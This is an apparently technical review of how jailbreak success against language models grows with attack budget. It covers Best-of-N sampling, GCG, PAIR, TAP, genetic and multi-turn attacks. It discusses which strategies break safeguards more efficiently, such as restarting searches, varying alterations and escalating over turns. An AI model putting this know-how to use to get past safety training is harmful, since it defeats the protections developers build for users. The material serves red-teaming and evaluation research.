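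The log-normal formula is less accurate with Granite's labels than with HarmBench's. It gives an exponent of 1.21 at N = 3,000, where the measured one is 0.89. The full five-constant law is not exactly Gaussian, which may explain part of the gap. The HarmBench labels deserve more weight, since a human audit on the 3B model found that most of Granite's flags were wrong. So the 7B data are convincing evidence that the exponent rises up to N = 3,000, but weaker evidence about the exact shape of the tail. Biroli's evidence that α and log h are Gaussian comes from separate fits to each request, which leave out requests with fewer than three successes, and those requests determine the exponent at large N.

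### New alterations and repeated completions

An attacker can use attempts to try new alterations or to sample more completions of one alteration. In the barrier model, the returns differ because all completions of an alteration share the same barrier, η. If η is high, another completion helps little, whereas a new alteration also has a newly drawn η.

For example, suppose that half of the alterations of a request succeed 20% of the time and the other half never succeed. Ten new alterations with one completion each give a 65% chance of at least one success. Ten completions of a single random alteration give a 45% chance, and more completions can't raise that above 50%. In general, if p is an alteration's chance of success per completion, the chance that M completions of one random alteration all fail is the average of (1 − p)^M over alterations. This is never lower than (1 − average p)^M,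 the chance that M new alterations with one completion each all fail.

In Biroli's model, the failure probability for a given request falls exponentially with the number of alterations, but with the number of completions of one alteration it eventually falls as a power law with exponent T/h. The mathematics is the same as in the mixture theorem, with alterations of varying quality in place of requests of varying difficulty. For a typical request on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct at T = 1, T/h is about 0.12, so ten times as many completions cut the chance of failure by only a quarter.

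Repeated completions are worth nearly as much as new alterations while M is well below exp(α), which is about 6 for a typical request on the 3B model and 8 on the 7B model. In that range, no alteration succeeds so often that a few completions would capture most of its benefit. Repeated completions can also save compute, because completions of the same alteration can share the processing of the prompt. If that processing takes as much compute as one completion, the most efficient attack on the 3B model uses about four completions per alteration. If a new alteration and a repeated completion take the same compute, one completion per alteration is best.

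The balance also differs between models. Gemma-2-9B-it has a typical baseline barrier of 2.7 and a typical h of 0.4, so the alterations are nearly interchangeable. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the baseline is 0.5 and h is about 7, so success depends mostly on which alteration the attacker draws.

Biroli also looked for the alteration's barrier inside the 3B model. On held-out requests, a linear readout of the model's internal state before it wrote anything explained 69% of the variation in success between alterations of the same request. Shifting the noise in the direction that this readout associated with a lower barrier raised the success rate from 5.6% to 16.4%, and shifting it the other way lowered the rate to 2.2%. Equal shifts in random directions had almost no effect. This is good evidence that much of an attempt's chance of success is fixed once the attacker has chosen the alteration.

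### The temperature test

In the formula for p, temperature divides the alteration's barrier η but leaves the baseline α alone. Measurements at T = 1 therefore imply a success probability at any other temperature:

p(T) = exp(−α(1 − 1/T)) · p(1)^(1/T).

If an alteration succeeds 2% of the time at T = 1 on a request with α = 1.81, its own barrier η is 2.10. Halving the temperature doubles η to 4.20 and lowers the success probability to 0.24%. If temperature acted on the whole barrier, the probability would fall to 0.04%.

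Biroli reran the grid for 100 requests on the 3B model at temperatures of 0.5, 0.75, 1.25 and 1.5, with the same alterations. The formula's prediction errors were 3.7 to 7.5 times smaller than those of the version in which temperature acts on the whole barrier. Estimates of α stayed flat across temperatures, as the barrier model requires. These results support splitting the barrier in two, but they don't test whether the exponent drifts, which depends on how difficulty varies between requests.

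The formula cannot hold down to zero temperature, where η/T becomes infinite and the formula implies that every attack fails. Hughes and colleagues ran their text attack at temperature 0 and found that success after 10,000 attempts fell by only 0.7 percentage points for Claude 3 Opus and by 27.7 points for Gemini 1.5 Pro, the largest drop among the text models. When they re-sent successful prompts at temperature 0, most either kept working or kept failing. At that setting, how the prompt is altered seems to determine almost completely whether the attack succeeds.

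### What a fixed exponent can still do

Defenders of the power law can best reply that a line fitted over a limited range can be a useful summary even if no exact power law exists. *Power-law distributions in empirical data* (2007) examined 24 data sets from many fields and found that log-normal and power-law behaviour are nearly identical over realistic ranges. For text attacks, Hughes and colleagues found that a line fitted to 1,000 attempts predicted success at 10,000 with an average error of 4.4 percentage points, which is good enough for many purposes.

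Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of axis. Hughes and colleagues fitted −log ASR, whose slope barely changed for most models. Recalculated for the failure rate, which Biroli uses, the slope in their data is higher from 1,000 to 10,000 attempts than from 100 to 1,000 for five of the six models. It rises from 0.29 to 0.37 for GPT-4o and from 0.10 to 0.15 for Gemini 1.5 Pro. Hughes and colleagues also noticed a slight downward bend for GPT-4o. But the Beta law also predicts that the slope rises before it plateaus, and that the plateau comes later for models on which single attempts rarely succeed, so these curves fit either account.

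Results for newer models do not settle the matter either. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan, in which attackers hid instructions in text the model reads. They succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. The slope of the attackers' failure rate rises from 0.16 to 0.25, but three attempt counts are too few to show whether the slope would level off.

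A single exponent is misleading when testers compare results from different ranges of N or extrapolate far. Under HarmBench's labels, a tester working near N = 100 on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct would measure an exponent of 0.24 and conclude that halving the failures takes 18 times as many attempts. Near N = 3,000, the exponent is 0.65, and halving them takes about three times as many. The strength of the attack also changes the exponent. On the 3B model, doubling the embedding noise from its lowest tested level cut the spread σ from 1.60 to 0.54, which makes the drift much faster.

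Biroli's case against a plateau rests on small open models and on embedding noise, which an outside attacker could not add. A control with character-level changes like those of Hughes and colleagues also fitted the barrier model, but it covered one model, 100 requests and 100 alterations. A second set of 200 requests, from HarmBench, used up to 2,000 alterations on the 3B model, but these were also embedding noise. Feng and colleagues instead used text attacks with 10,000 attempts per request, and the Beta distribution passed most of their tests. The two sides have therefore not yet tested their laws at large N on the same kind of attack.

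Deciding between them would require measuring the local exponent well beyond the point where a Beta curve flattens. *Gibrat's law for cities* (2009) addresses the same problem for city sizes, where a log-normal distribution looks like a power law with a slowly rising exponent. The apparent exponent for cities changed by 1.5 over a hundredfold range, and according to the paper, a powerful test could distinguish the two distributions over a hundredfold to thousandfold range. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the exponent changes by only about 0.5 over a hundredfold range, so the test needs more data.

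If the trend in the Granite measurements continued, the exponent on that model would be about 1.2 at N = 30,000, while the matched Beta curve would stay at 0.9. By then only about 0.4% of requests would remain unbroken, or one or two in a set of 400. To leave a few dozen unbroken, a test would need about 10,000 requests, each tried with new text alterations, scored by a reliable judge, and continued past the first success. Only requests that rarely succeed in the first thousand attempts would need all 30,000, because the others contribute almost nothing to the failure rate at that budget.

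## The case for a switch to exponential growth

Both the Beta law and Biroli's barrier model allow for requests that are almost impossible to break. Indranil Halder, Annesya Banerjee and Cengiz Pehlevan of Harvard's Kempner Institute argue that a strong enough attack leaves no such requests, and that the failure rate then falls exponentially. Their law has two forms. With a weak attack or none,

F(N) ≈ C·N^(−ν),

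which is the familiar power law with ν as its exponent. When the attacker adds a strong adversarial text to the prompt,

F(N) ≈ C·N^(−ν)·e^(−μN).

They call this a change from polynomial to exponential growth in attack success, although it is the failure rate that changes exponentially. The table shows the effect of a small μ when ν = 0.4 and C = 1.

| Attempts N | Failure rate, μ = 0 | Failure rate, μ = 0.001 | Local exponent, μ = 0.001 |
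|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 39.8% | 39.4% | 0.41 |
| 100 | 15.8% | 14.3% | 0.5 |
| 1,000 | 6.3% | 2.3% | 1.4 |
| 10,000 | 2.5% | 0.0001% | 10.4 |

The local exponent, ν + μN, grows linearly with N, whereas in Biroli's model it grows roughly with log N. The two columns of failure rates are nearly the same up to 100 attempts but differ by a factor of about 20,000 at 10,000 attempts. A tester who sees a straight line up to some budget N can conclude only that μ is small compared with 1/N.

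### Why a minimum success probability produces an exponential

Let p_min be the lowest single-attempt success probability of any request, and suppose it is above zero. Every request then survives N attempts with probability at most (1 − p_min)^N, and so does the average:

F(N) ≤ (1 − p_min)^N = e^(−μN), where μ = −log(1 − p_min).

For small p_min, μ is almost equal to p_min. For example, if the safest request has a 1% chance of an unsafe answer, μ is 0.01005.

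The failure rate cannot fall at a faster exponential rate either. For any probability q slightly above p_min, a positive share s of the requests has a success probability below q, so F(N) is at least s·(1 − q)^N. Since q can be arbitrarily close to p_min, the long-run rate is exactly μ.

The factor N^(−ν) comes from how many requests lie close to the minimum. Write each request's chance of a safe answer as e^(−μ)·(1 − ε), where ε = 0 for the safest request and is larger for easier ones. The failure rate becomes

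F(N) = e^(−μN) × the average of (1 − ε)^N.

This average has the same form as the one in the mixture theorem, with ε in place of p. Halder and colleagues assume that the share of requests with ε below a small value x is about c·x^ν. The steps of the mixture theorem then give

F(N) ≈ c·Γ(ν + 1)·N^(−ν)·e^(−μN).

If μ = 0, the safest requests are almost perfectly safe and the formula reduces to the ordinary power law. If ν = 0, a fixed share c of the requests is exactly at the minimum and the curve eventually becomes a pure exponential.

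Schaeffer and colleagues had already derived one case of this law. They found that when success probabilities are log-uniform between a lower limit a and some upper limit, the failure rate is proportional to (1 − a)^N / N for large N. Here μ = −log(1 − a), and ν = 1 because the density just above a is finite and positive, which makes the share of requests within a small distance of a proportional to that distance.

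The theorem is sound, so any dispute is about its assumption that a minimum chance of success holds for every request in the population, including very rare ones. Suppose 99% of requests have at least a 1% chance of success per attempt and the other 1% follow the Beta distribution from the earlier example, with α = 0.4 and β = 4. The failure rate falls steeply at first, but it is still about 0.11% after 1,000 attempts and 0.04% after 10,000, because the remaining failures follow a power law. A test with 100 requests has a 37% chance of including none from the second group, and its curve would then look exponential throughout.

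### The spin-glass model

To explain why a strong attack might create a minimum, Halder and colleagues built a simplified model of text generation from the physics of spin glasses, which are magnets with randomly conflicting forces between their atoms. The model generates strings of binary values instead of text. The prompt sets random couplings between these values, and the couplings determine each string's energy. Strings with lower energy are more likely. At low temperature, the likely strings form many separate clusters. Halder and colleagues label some of these clusters unsafe, tending to choose the most probable ones first. An injected prompt acts like a magnetic field that pulls generation towards the centres of the unsafe clusters, without changing the labels. Under a weak field, μ is zero because for some prompts almost all the probability remains in safe clusters, while under a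 strong field, μ is positive because every prompt has some probability of an unsafe output. In the abstract, they equate short injected prompts with a weak field and long ones with a strong field.

This model shows that the theorem's assumption can arise from a simple mechanism. It is weaker evidence about real language models, whose outputs need not cluster in this way. But it usefully predicts that lengthening the injected text should turn a straight log-log curve into one that bends downwards.

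### Experiments with injected prompts

Halder and colleagues sampled each model repeatedly on three versions of each request: the plain request, one with text found by GCG, and one with text found by AutoDAN, an algorithm that evolves readable jailbreak prompts. Mistral-7B, a small open language model, judged the responses. The main tests used instruction-tuned models from the Llama family and from OLMo, the Allen Institute for AI's family of open models. According to the abstract, the models had 3 to 70 billion parameters, and the main trends held for both attacks and for both sets of requests, AdvBench and HarmBench.

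The horizontal axis shows only the number of samples drawn after the attacker has found the injected text, so a curve plotted against total compute would start much further to the right. These samples are independent draws from a fixed prompt, so each request's probability of success is constant, as the theorem requires.

Failures followed a power law without injection, but with it the curve for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct bent well away from a straight line. Halder and colleagues also plotted the distribution of this model's safe-answer probabilities across AdvBench requests, with and without the GCG text. The text changed the distribution at its safest end. This change is more direct evidence of a switch than the bend is, because μ and ν both depend on that end of the distribution.

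A stronger OpenAI model, which Halder and colleagues call "GPT-Turbo-4.5", stayed close to the power law even under attack. They conclude that the form of the law depends on how strong the attack is relative to the model's safety training. "GPT-Turbo-4.5" is presumably GPT-4.5 Preview, since *Prompt Length Exponential Jailbreak*, an entry in the software company Promptfoo's catalogue of attacks, lists that model among the ten the paper tested.

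The comparison does not show whether the difference comes from better safety training or a poorly matched attack. Promptfoo reports that the team optimised the injected suffix on Vicuna-7B, an older open chat model built on Llama 2, so the suffix may work better on Llama models than on OpenAI's. Either way, the attack on GPT-4.5 was effectively weak, and the straight line shows only that μ was small over the range of N the team measured.

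### Llama 3 8B in the Best-of-N data

Llama 3 8B was the only model in Hughes and colleagues' Best-of-N experiment that did not follow a power law. Schaeffer and colleagues explain that the attack succeeded on all 159 requests within its budget, so the model lacked the heavy tail of very hard requests that produces a power law.

This explanation holds for the 159 requests, but it doesn't show that a larger set would lack a hard tail. If the true failure rate after N attempts were N^(−0.75), it would be 0.1% at 10,000 attempts, and there would still be an 85% chance that attacks would succeed on all 159 requests in a random set. An exponent of that size is plausible, since Feng and colleagues fitted 0.81 to the closely related Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct under one judge.

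The resampling that Hughes and colleagues used to estimate the curve adds to the problem. Once every request has a recorded success, the estimated failure rate reaches exactly zero at the largest number of attempts any request needed. The curve must then drop steeply on logarithmic axes, whatever the true distribution of difficulty.

### The finite-test-set objection

In *Escaping Alignment*, Biroli argues that the exponential is a side effect of testing on a limited number of requests. For a set of P requests, the failure rate is

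F(N) = [(1 − p₁)^N + (1 − p₂)^N + … + (1 − p_P)^N] / P.

Each term falls exponentially, and the term for the hardest request falls most slowly. As N grows, the other terms become negligible and leave

F(N) ≈ (1 − p_min)^N / P.

This is the case ν = 0 and c = 1/P of Halder and colleagues' theorem. Any finite set of breakable requests therefore satisfies their assumption, because one request must have the lowest success probability. The curve must end in an exponential even if the set comes from a population with no minimum success probability.

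Biroli calls 1/p_min the resolution budget of the test set. The curve can show how difficulty is distributed across the population only up to roughly this budget, after which it mostly describes the hardest request. A simple sign that the budget has been exceeded is a failure rate below 1/P, where P is the number of requests, because fewer than one request then remains unbroken on average. For 400 requests, this threshold is 0.25%.

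Biroli's data on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct show the effect. Under Granite's labels, the resolution budget was 111 attempts, and the measured curve followed the barrier model until about that point, then diverged from it. The local exponent jumped from about 2 to about 100, close to the 90 that the hardest request alone would give at N = 10,000.

He then drew 300 random subsets of the requests at each of several sizes and took the median curve for each size. The curves followed the same path until the hardest request in the subset dominated. Larger subsets diverged from that path at larger budgets, as Biroli's explanation requires. If the model itself had a minimum success probability, the budget at which the curves diverge would stop increasing once the subsets were large enough to include requests near that minimum.

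The 7B model is a further test because no single request dominates its curve up to N = 3,000. If the exponent had grown as ν + μN, about two-thirds of its rise between N = 30 and N = 3,000 would have come after N = 1,000. In Biroli's measurements, only about a quarter of the rise came after that point, under either judge, so there is no sign of a genuine exponential factor for random alterations of this model.

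### How far the objection reaches

The arithmetic applies to any attack that samples repeatedly with fixed odds of success, including the injected prompts of Halder and colleagues, and it accounts for the main patterns in their results. Injection raises success probabilities, including that of the hardest request, so the resolution budget falls and the exponential end of the curve moves into the measured range. Without injection, or on a model that resists the injected text, that end may lie beyond the measured range, so that the measured part of the curve looks like a power law.

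An exponential must appear eventually, but that doesn't show it is the bend Halder and colleagues saw. If a curve becomes exponential while 5% of 400 requests remain unbroken, about 20 requests are still contributing to it, so one hard request can't explain the shape. Such a curve would mean that many requests have similar success probabilities near the bottom of the range.

Biroli's experiments used only random alterations, so they do not directly test a strong injected attack. He says his model does not cover attacks such as GCG and AutoDAN, which improve a prompt step by step. An optimised suffix could plausibly have effects that random noise does not, such as suppressing refusal to a similar degree on every request.

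A strong attack could also produce a bend without any minimum, by narrowing the spread of difficulty. Under the log-normal formula with the values for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct (μ = 3.07 and σ = 0.55, where this μ is the average barrier), the local exponent is about 0.5 at N = 10, 1.1 at N = 30 and 2.4 at N = 100. A power-exponential law that matches the values at 10 and 100 gives 0.9 at N = 30, which is hard to distinguish from 1.1 in real data. At N = 1,000 the log-normal formula gives 6.6 and the power-exponential law gives 22, but the log-normal failure rate there is about two in a million, too low to measure with any practical number of requests.

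The judge's errors can also create a minimum success rate. If it wrongly counts 1% of harmless responses as successful attacks, every request appears to have at least a 1% chance of success, and μ cannot be lower than about 0.01. Biroli's exponential seems to result partly from such errors. In a human audit of the 20 hardest requests on the 3B model, only 2 of the 97 responses flagged by Granite alone were harmful. Under the stricter HarmBench judge, the predicted resolution budget rises from about 100 to about 20,000, beyond the 10,000 attempts in the test.

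Halder and colleagues used the same judge with and without injection, so a constant judge error rate would have bent both sets of curves. But that rate may vary, because injected text can produce strange responses. In one of Biroli's experiments, about 1% of the noise alterations put the model into an abnormal internal state. Granite flagged 65% of the model's responses in that state, while HarmBench's classifier flagged 0.4%.

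### An experiment that could decide

Researchers could test this directly by repeating the injected attack on increasingly large sets of requests, with the same model, injected text and judge, and checking whether the bend moves. They could begin with random subsets of the requests already tested, which needs no new sampling. The table gives the expected resolution budget under different distributions of difficulty. The log-normal rows use the values Biroli fitted under Granite, with the average barrier of the hardest request in a set of each size.

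| Distribution of success probabilities | Budget with 400 requests | Budget with 4,000 requests |
|---|---|---|
| True minimum of 1% | at most 100 | at most 100 |
| Log-normal, σ = 0.55 (Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct) | 110 | 160 |
| Log-normal, σ = 1.76 (Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct) | 15,000 | 48,000 |
| Beta, α = 0.4 and β = 4 | 16 million | 5 billion |

When the spread of difficulty is as narrow as on the 3B model, ten times as many requests move the bend by a factor of only about 1.4, which a tester could mistake for no movement. On the 7B model, the same increase should move the bend by a factor of three, but a strong injected attack may narrow the spread there too. Testers would therefore need to measure the spread under the injected attack before deciding how many requests to use.

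The new requests must also be comparable to the old ones. Adding only easy requests would leave the hardest one unchanged, so the bend would look fixed. Adding requests on an unusually well-guarded topic would move the bend for reasons unrelated to sample size. Drawing every set at random from one large pool avoids both problems. People should then check the judge's verdicts on the hardest requests in each set, since those few verdicts determine where the bend appears.

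## The case for saturation when attacks search

The three laws discussed so far assume that attempts are independent and that each request has a fixed chance of success. A search attack violates both assumptions, because each attempt depends on the results of earlier ones. The mixture theorem therefore doesn't apply to search attacks, and their success rate can level off below 100% even on requests that another attack would break.

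Let h(k) be the chance that attempt k succeeds on a request, given that all earlier attempts failed. When each h is small, the chance that all N attempts fail is close to e^(−H), where H is the sum of the h values. The shape of the curve depends on how quickly h falls:

- If h stays constant, failures fall exponentially, as they do when an attacker resamples a single request.
- If h(k) = b/k, H grows as b·log N and failures fall as N^(−b). A search can therefore follow a power law on a single request, without any spread of difficulty.
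- If h falls much faster, for example by half at each attempt, H stays finite and the curve has a ceiling.

Let h(k) be the chance that attempt k succeeds when all earlier attempts have failed, and suppose h(1) is 20%. If h halves with every attempt, the cumulative success rate never passes 35%. If h(k) is 0.2/k instead, the cumulative success rate reaches 66% after 100 attempts and 78% after 1,000, and it keeps rising.

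After N attempts at each request in a benchmark, the local exponent of the failure rate is roughly N times the fraction of unbroken requests that the next attempt breaks. This exponent is constant under a power law, rises in Biroli's barrier model, and falls to zero if attack success levels off below 100%. A saturating curve must therefore become horizontal when both axes are logarithmic. On ordinary axes, a slow power law also looks flat after a while.

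### Depth and width

Search attacks divide their budget between depth (the number of rounds that build on one another) and width (the number of alternatives in each round).

| Search | What happens in a round | Depth | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refinement | An attacker model reads the last prompt and response, then writes a new prompt | Rounds of rewriting | Parallel runs, often one |
| Tree | An attacker model writes several versions of each surviving prompt, and the search drops the weakest | Levels of the tree | Prompts kept per level |
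| Genetic | The search combines and mutates the best prompts in a population | Generations | Population size |
| Gradient | Gradients suggest changes to a suffix, and the search keeps the best candidate | Steps | Candidates per step |

Attacks can use the same budget to search in very different ways. He et al. ran PAIR, the standard refinement attack, as a single chain of up to 100 rounds, and ran TAP as a tree search ten prompts wide and ten levels deep.

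*Breadth Beats Depth* (2026) reports that several GCG-based attacks succeed more often, and in less time, when they explore a broader pool of suffixes. The reason may be that deep searches waste many of their steps. But the paper also introduces an objective that concentrates on the hardest requests, which may account for part of the gain.

### A saturating exponential on a compute axis

Wang and colleagues make the most direct case for saturation. They treat each attack as an optimisation with limited compute. Their four families are gradient-style optimisation, refinement by prompting, sampling followed by selection, and genetic search. To each curve of success against FLOPs, they fit the saturating exponential

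ASR = A·(1 − e^(−B/t)).

The ceiling A is the success the attack would approach with unlimited compute, and success approaches it at rate 1/t. Success reaches 63% of the ceiling at B = t and 95% at B = 3t, and each additional 0.69t of compute halves the remaining distance. The initial gain per FLOP is A/t, so an attack with a low ceiling can still start quickly if t is small.

Wang and colleagues found that prompt-based attacks tended to use compute most efficiently. To explain this, they compared prompt rewrites with optimisation updates from the same starting state, and the rewrites made better progress. They also found that misinformation was usually easier to elicit than other kinds of harm.

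Other studies only partly support that ranking. In *Risk Under Pressure*, PAIR needed 39 teraFLOPs (trillions of operations) per request to reach 50% success on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, while GCG needed 400 and an attack that picked ready-made templates at random needed only 23. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* reports the opposite order for PAIR and GCG, with average success rates across ten models of 13% for PAIR, 28% for GCG and 89% for a random search over suffixes. The random search starts from a hand-written template, which may explain much of its lead. The efficiency of a family of attacks therefore depends heavily on which attack represents it.

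The formula also assumes that a share A of the requests all have the same constant chance of breaking per unit of compute and that the rest have no chance. If the breakable requests differ in difficulty, as they clearly did in the Best-of-N experiments, the curve approaches its ceiling more slowly.

### Eleven attacks with 100 calls each

He and colleagues provide data to check this. They compared 11 attacks that need no access to the target's internals: three fixed lists of templates, Best-of-N, and seven attacks driven by an attacker model. Each attack could make at most 100 calls to the target per request. All targets ran at temperature 0, and the classifier Llama Guard 4 judged the responses.

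The table gives attack success on JailbreakBench, a public set of 100 harmful requests, averaged over five target models from the Llama 3.1, gpt-oss and GPT-4o families. The last two columns give the local exponent of the failure rate, calculated from those averages.

| Attack | ASR@10 | ASR@30 | ASR@100 | Exponent, 10 to 30 | Exponent, 30 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReNeLLM (rewriting inside a scenario) | 92.4% | 97.8% | 99.4% | 1.13 | 1.08 |
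| Best-of-N | 38.4% | 59.6% | 78.6% | 0.38 | 0.53 |
| Rainbow Teaming (archive of strategies) | 33.4% | 55.0% | 77.2% | 0.36 | 0.56 |
| TAP (tree search) | 45.2% | 59.6% | 71.6% | 0.28 | 0.29 |
| AutoDAN-Turbo (reuse of learned strategies) | 34.4% | 44.6% | 60.6% | 0.15 | 0.28 |
| PAIR (refinement) | 36.8% | 43.0% | 54.4% | 0.09 | 0.19 |
| AutoDAN (genetic search) | 14.0% | 33.8% | 44.2% | 0.24 | 0.14 |
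| GPTFuzzer (mutation of a prompt pool) | 23.6% | 30.2% | 39.8% | 0.08 | 0.12 |

If these attacks were close to a ceiling below 100%, their exponents would be falling towards zero. Only AutoDAN's clearly is, and its settings, a population of ten over eight generations, also limit it to about 80 candidates. PAIR improves slowly but has not saturated. TAP appears to flatten on ordinary axes, gaining 14 points from 10 to 30 calls and 12 points over the next 70, but its exponent barely changes.

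A saturating exponential also fits the TAP averages poorly. The next table compares it with a logistic curve. Each formula has two constants, chosen here to match the data at 10 and 100 calls.

| Calls | TAP, measured | Saturating exponential | Logistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.4% | 6.8% | 21.2% |
| 5 | 36.4% | 28.1% | 37.1% |
| 10 | 45.2% | 45.2% | 45.2% |
| 30 | 59.6% | 68.0% | 58.4% |
| 50 | 65.4% | 71.1% | 64.3% |
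| 100 | 71.6% | 71.6% | 71.6% |

The exponential nearly reaches its 72% ceiling by 50 calls, when the attack's success rate was still rising steadily. Averaging over five targets could stretch the measured curve, but an exponential also levels off too early on a single target. Against Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Rainbow Teaming needed 3 calls to reach 30% success, 11 to reach 60% and 82 to reach 90%. An exponential that passes through the 60% point and levels off at 94%, the attack's measured success at 100 calls, would reach 90% at 34 calls.

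### When the axis counts only what the attacker spends

The exponential fits much better if the horizontal axis shows the average budget used instead of the budget limit. An attack that stops at its first success makes no further calls for that request. Rainbow Teaming made an average of 3.5 calls to its attacker model per request by the time it reached 30% success, 7.5 by 60% and 20.0 by 90%. An exponential with the same 94% ceiling, again matched at 60%, predicts 23 calls at 90%, close to the actual 20.0.

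*Risk Under Pressure* uses this kind of axis, plotting success against the average FLOPs used per request up to the first success. Raising the attempt limit N by one adds compute only for requests that are still unbroken, so the increase in average compute is proportional to the failure rate. If the failure rate falls as N^(−b) with b below 1, average compute grows as N^(1−b), and the failure rate falls as average compute to the power −b/(1 − b). For b = 0.4, that power is −0.67. If every attempt on every request has the same chance of success, the plot is a straight line up to 100%.

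Stopping early therefore makes a curve steeper without any change in the attack. A real ceiling appears whichever quantity is plotted, because the attack keeps using compute on requests it cannot break. Readers need to know which of the two quantities the FLOPs axis shows to interpret a fitted exponential.

### Where the crossover moves

On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, TAP led Best-of-N at 5 calls but trailed at 100. Over that range, failures fell with an average exponent of 0.51 for TAP and 0.88 for Best-of-N. TAP's tree search used feedback to do well early, but its later attempts succeeded on a smaller share of the remaining cases.

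This result does not hold for every target. On GPT-4o, TAP still led Best-of-N at 100 calls, by 85.0% to 54.5%. He and colleagues also tested newer models with a limit of 20 calls, using GPT-4o as the judge. TAP succeeded on 50% of requests against GPT-5, compared with 7% for Best-of-N. The corresponding rates were 43% and 12% against Claude Sonnet 4.6, and 12% and 2% against Gemini 3.1 Pro. If Best-of-N ever overtakes TAP on these models, it does so well beyond 20 calls.

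### Smooth gains against classifiers

Howe and colleagues found no ceiling on attack success in most of their experiments. They attacked models from the Pythia and Qwen2.5 families, mostly trained as classifiers for tasks such as spotting spam, and counted an attack as successful when its added text turned a correct answer into a wrong one. They used GCG, BEAST (a beam search that builds a suffix token by token), and a baseline that keeps drawing random tokens. Across models, sizes and attacks, success rose smoothly with compute, roughly following a logistic curve.

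A logistic curve of this kind slows down only because it approaches 100%. It may suit classifiers partly because the search optimises exactly what the judge measures, since a lower loss makes the wrong label more likely. In a jailbreak, GCG usually optimises the probability of an agreeable opening, but a model can begin agreeably and then refuse, so the search may fully optimise its objective without getting the model to comply. Howe and colleagues did see similar behaviour in their one test with generated answers, on Qwen2.5 chat models, but that is much less data.

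They also compared the attacker's compute with the defender's. In adversarial training, the developer attacks the model, adds the successful examples to its training data and repeats. On the spam task with Pythia, an attack using 0.0001% of the model's pretraining compute succeeded half the time before adversarial training. After adversarial training that used 0.001% of pretraining compute, the same attack succeeded less than 10% of the time. Success still rose smoothly with attack compute, with no visible plateau.

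Howe and colleagues plotted the attack compute needed for 2% success against the compute spent on adversarial training, on logarithmic axes. A slope of 1 would mean that the attacker must double their compute whenever the defender does. Every measured slope was below 1. At a slope of 0.5, for instance, the attacker would need only 1.4 times as much compute each time the defender doubled theirs. The curves for larger models were better for the defender, and if that trend continued, attacking would eventually take more compute than defending.

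### Telling a plateau from a slow power law

A direct test of saturation is to continue the attack only on the unbroken requests. Under a power law with exponent b, raising the total budget tenfold breaks a share 1 − 10^(−b) of them, or 21% even when b is only 0.1. If 50 requests remain, a tester should expect about ten more successes, and seeing none would be very strong evidence against that exponent. Doubling the budget is a much weaker test, because at the same exponent it would produce no successes 3% of the time.

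If the curve really is flat, the cause determines what would make it rise again. The simplest cause is that the attack has run out of new prompts. A list of K templates, each sent once at temperature 0, cannot improve after K calls, because resending a template gives the same response. The CodeAttack list of eight templates reached 95.5% success on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with HarmBench requests and 11% on Claude Sonnet 4.6 with JailbreakBench requests, and further calls could not have raised either rate. This plateau starts at a known budget, and adding templates or sampling at a nonzero temperature should end it. *Breaking the Ceiling* argues that a predefined set of strategies limits many attacks in this way, and reports much higher success after splitting strategies into components and recombining them.

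If an attack picks templates from such a list at random, its success curve can resemble a saturating exponential. Suppose j of the eight templates break a given request and the others never do. The chance that all N picks fail is (1 − j/8)^N, so the curve approaches a ceiling exponentially, and the ceiling is set by the share of requests that no template breaks (j = 0). Stopping rules can also create a plateau. In *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, each attack stops by its own criteria, so some never use their full budget.

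A search can also get stuck making small changes to a prompt that will never work. Restarting from a different point reveals this. Suppose a run has a 20% chance of success in its first ten steps and almost none afterwards. One run of 100 steps then succeeds about 20% of the time, while ten independent runs of ten steps succeed 89% of the time. If success followed a slow power law only because of differences in difficulty, restarting would not improve it.

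When an attack restarts, each full run is an independent attempt with a fixed chance of success on a given request, so the mixture theorem applies to the number of runs, just as it applies to the number of samples in resampling. The same attack can therefore saturate as its runs get longer and follow a power law as the number of runs grows.

Even if an attacker model doesn't get stuck, it may write many nearly identical prompts. If N attempts contain only about N^g different ideas, with g below 1, a power law with exponent b becomes one with exponent b·g. The curve gets shallower but has no ceiling unless the supply of ideas is finite. A tester can detect this by plotting success against the number of clearly different prompts, or by changing the attacker model. On HarmBench, replacing Qwen2.5-7B with Mistral-7B as the attacker raised AutoDAN's average success from 27.7% to 49.0%. The same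 change raised Rainbow Teaming's success on gpt-oss-120b from none of the 200 requests to 22%. He and colleagues suggest that AutoDAN-Turbo struggles on the gpt-oss models because their uniform refusals give the search little to learn from.

The remaining possibility is that the method cannot break certain requests at all. Trying another method on those requests can show whether they are breakable by other means. With 20 calls on GPT-5, Best-of-N succeeded on 7% of requests and ReNeLLM on 31%, but an attack that He and colleagues assembled from existing techniques succeeded on 85%. Most of the requests that the first two failed to break were therefore breakable. A ceiling fitted to one attack is weak evidence of the highest success rate a determined attacker could reach.

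### Multi-turn attacks and fresh attempts

Many newer search attacks take place inside a conversation, with the earlier turns in the target's context. A typical attack begins with harmless questions and moves gradually towards the forbidden request. Each turn is another call to the target, so a fair comparison must give a single-turn attack as many fresh attempts as the conversation has turns.

The most striking comparisons do not match the number of calls between single-turn and multi-turn attacks. *AutoAdv* (2025) reports 86% success over five turns against 35% for single-turn attacks. If every request had a 35% chance per attempt, five fresh attempts would succeed 88% of the time. If the chance instead varied across requests, following a Beta distribution with the same average and α = 0.4, five attempts would succeed 62% of the time. The conversation itself could therefore explain anything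 from none of the gap to a large part of it. *MultiBreak* (2026) finds that the lead of multi-turn attacks grows with the number of turns, but it compares each conversation with one single-turn attempt, so the difference in calls grows too.

*Not All Turns Matter* (2026) compares attacks with more closely matched budgets. It gives multi-turn attacks up to five turns and adjusts the single-turn attacks to use a similar number of target calls. PAIR, for instance, gets five queries. But PAIR also learns from earlier responses, so this is a comparison of two kinds of search and doesn't show how well either would do relative to independent attempts.

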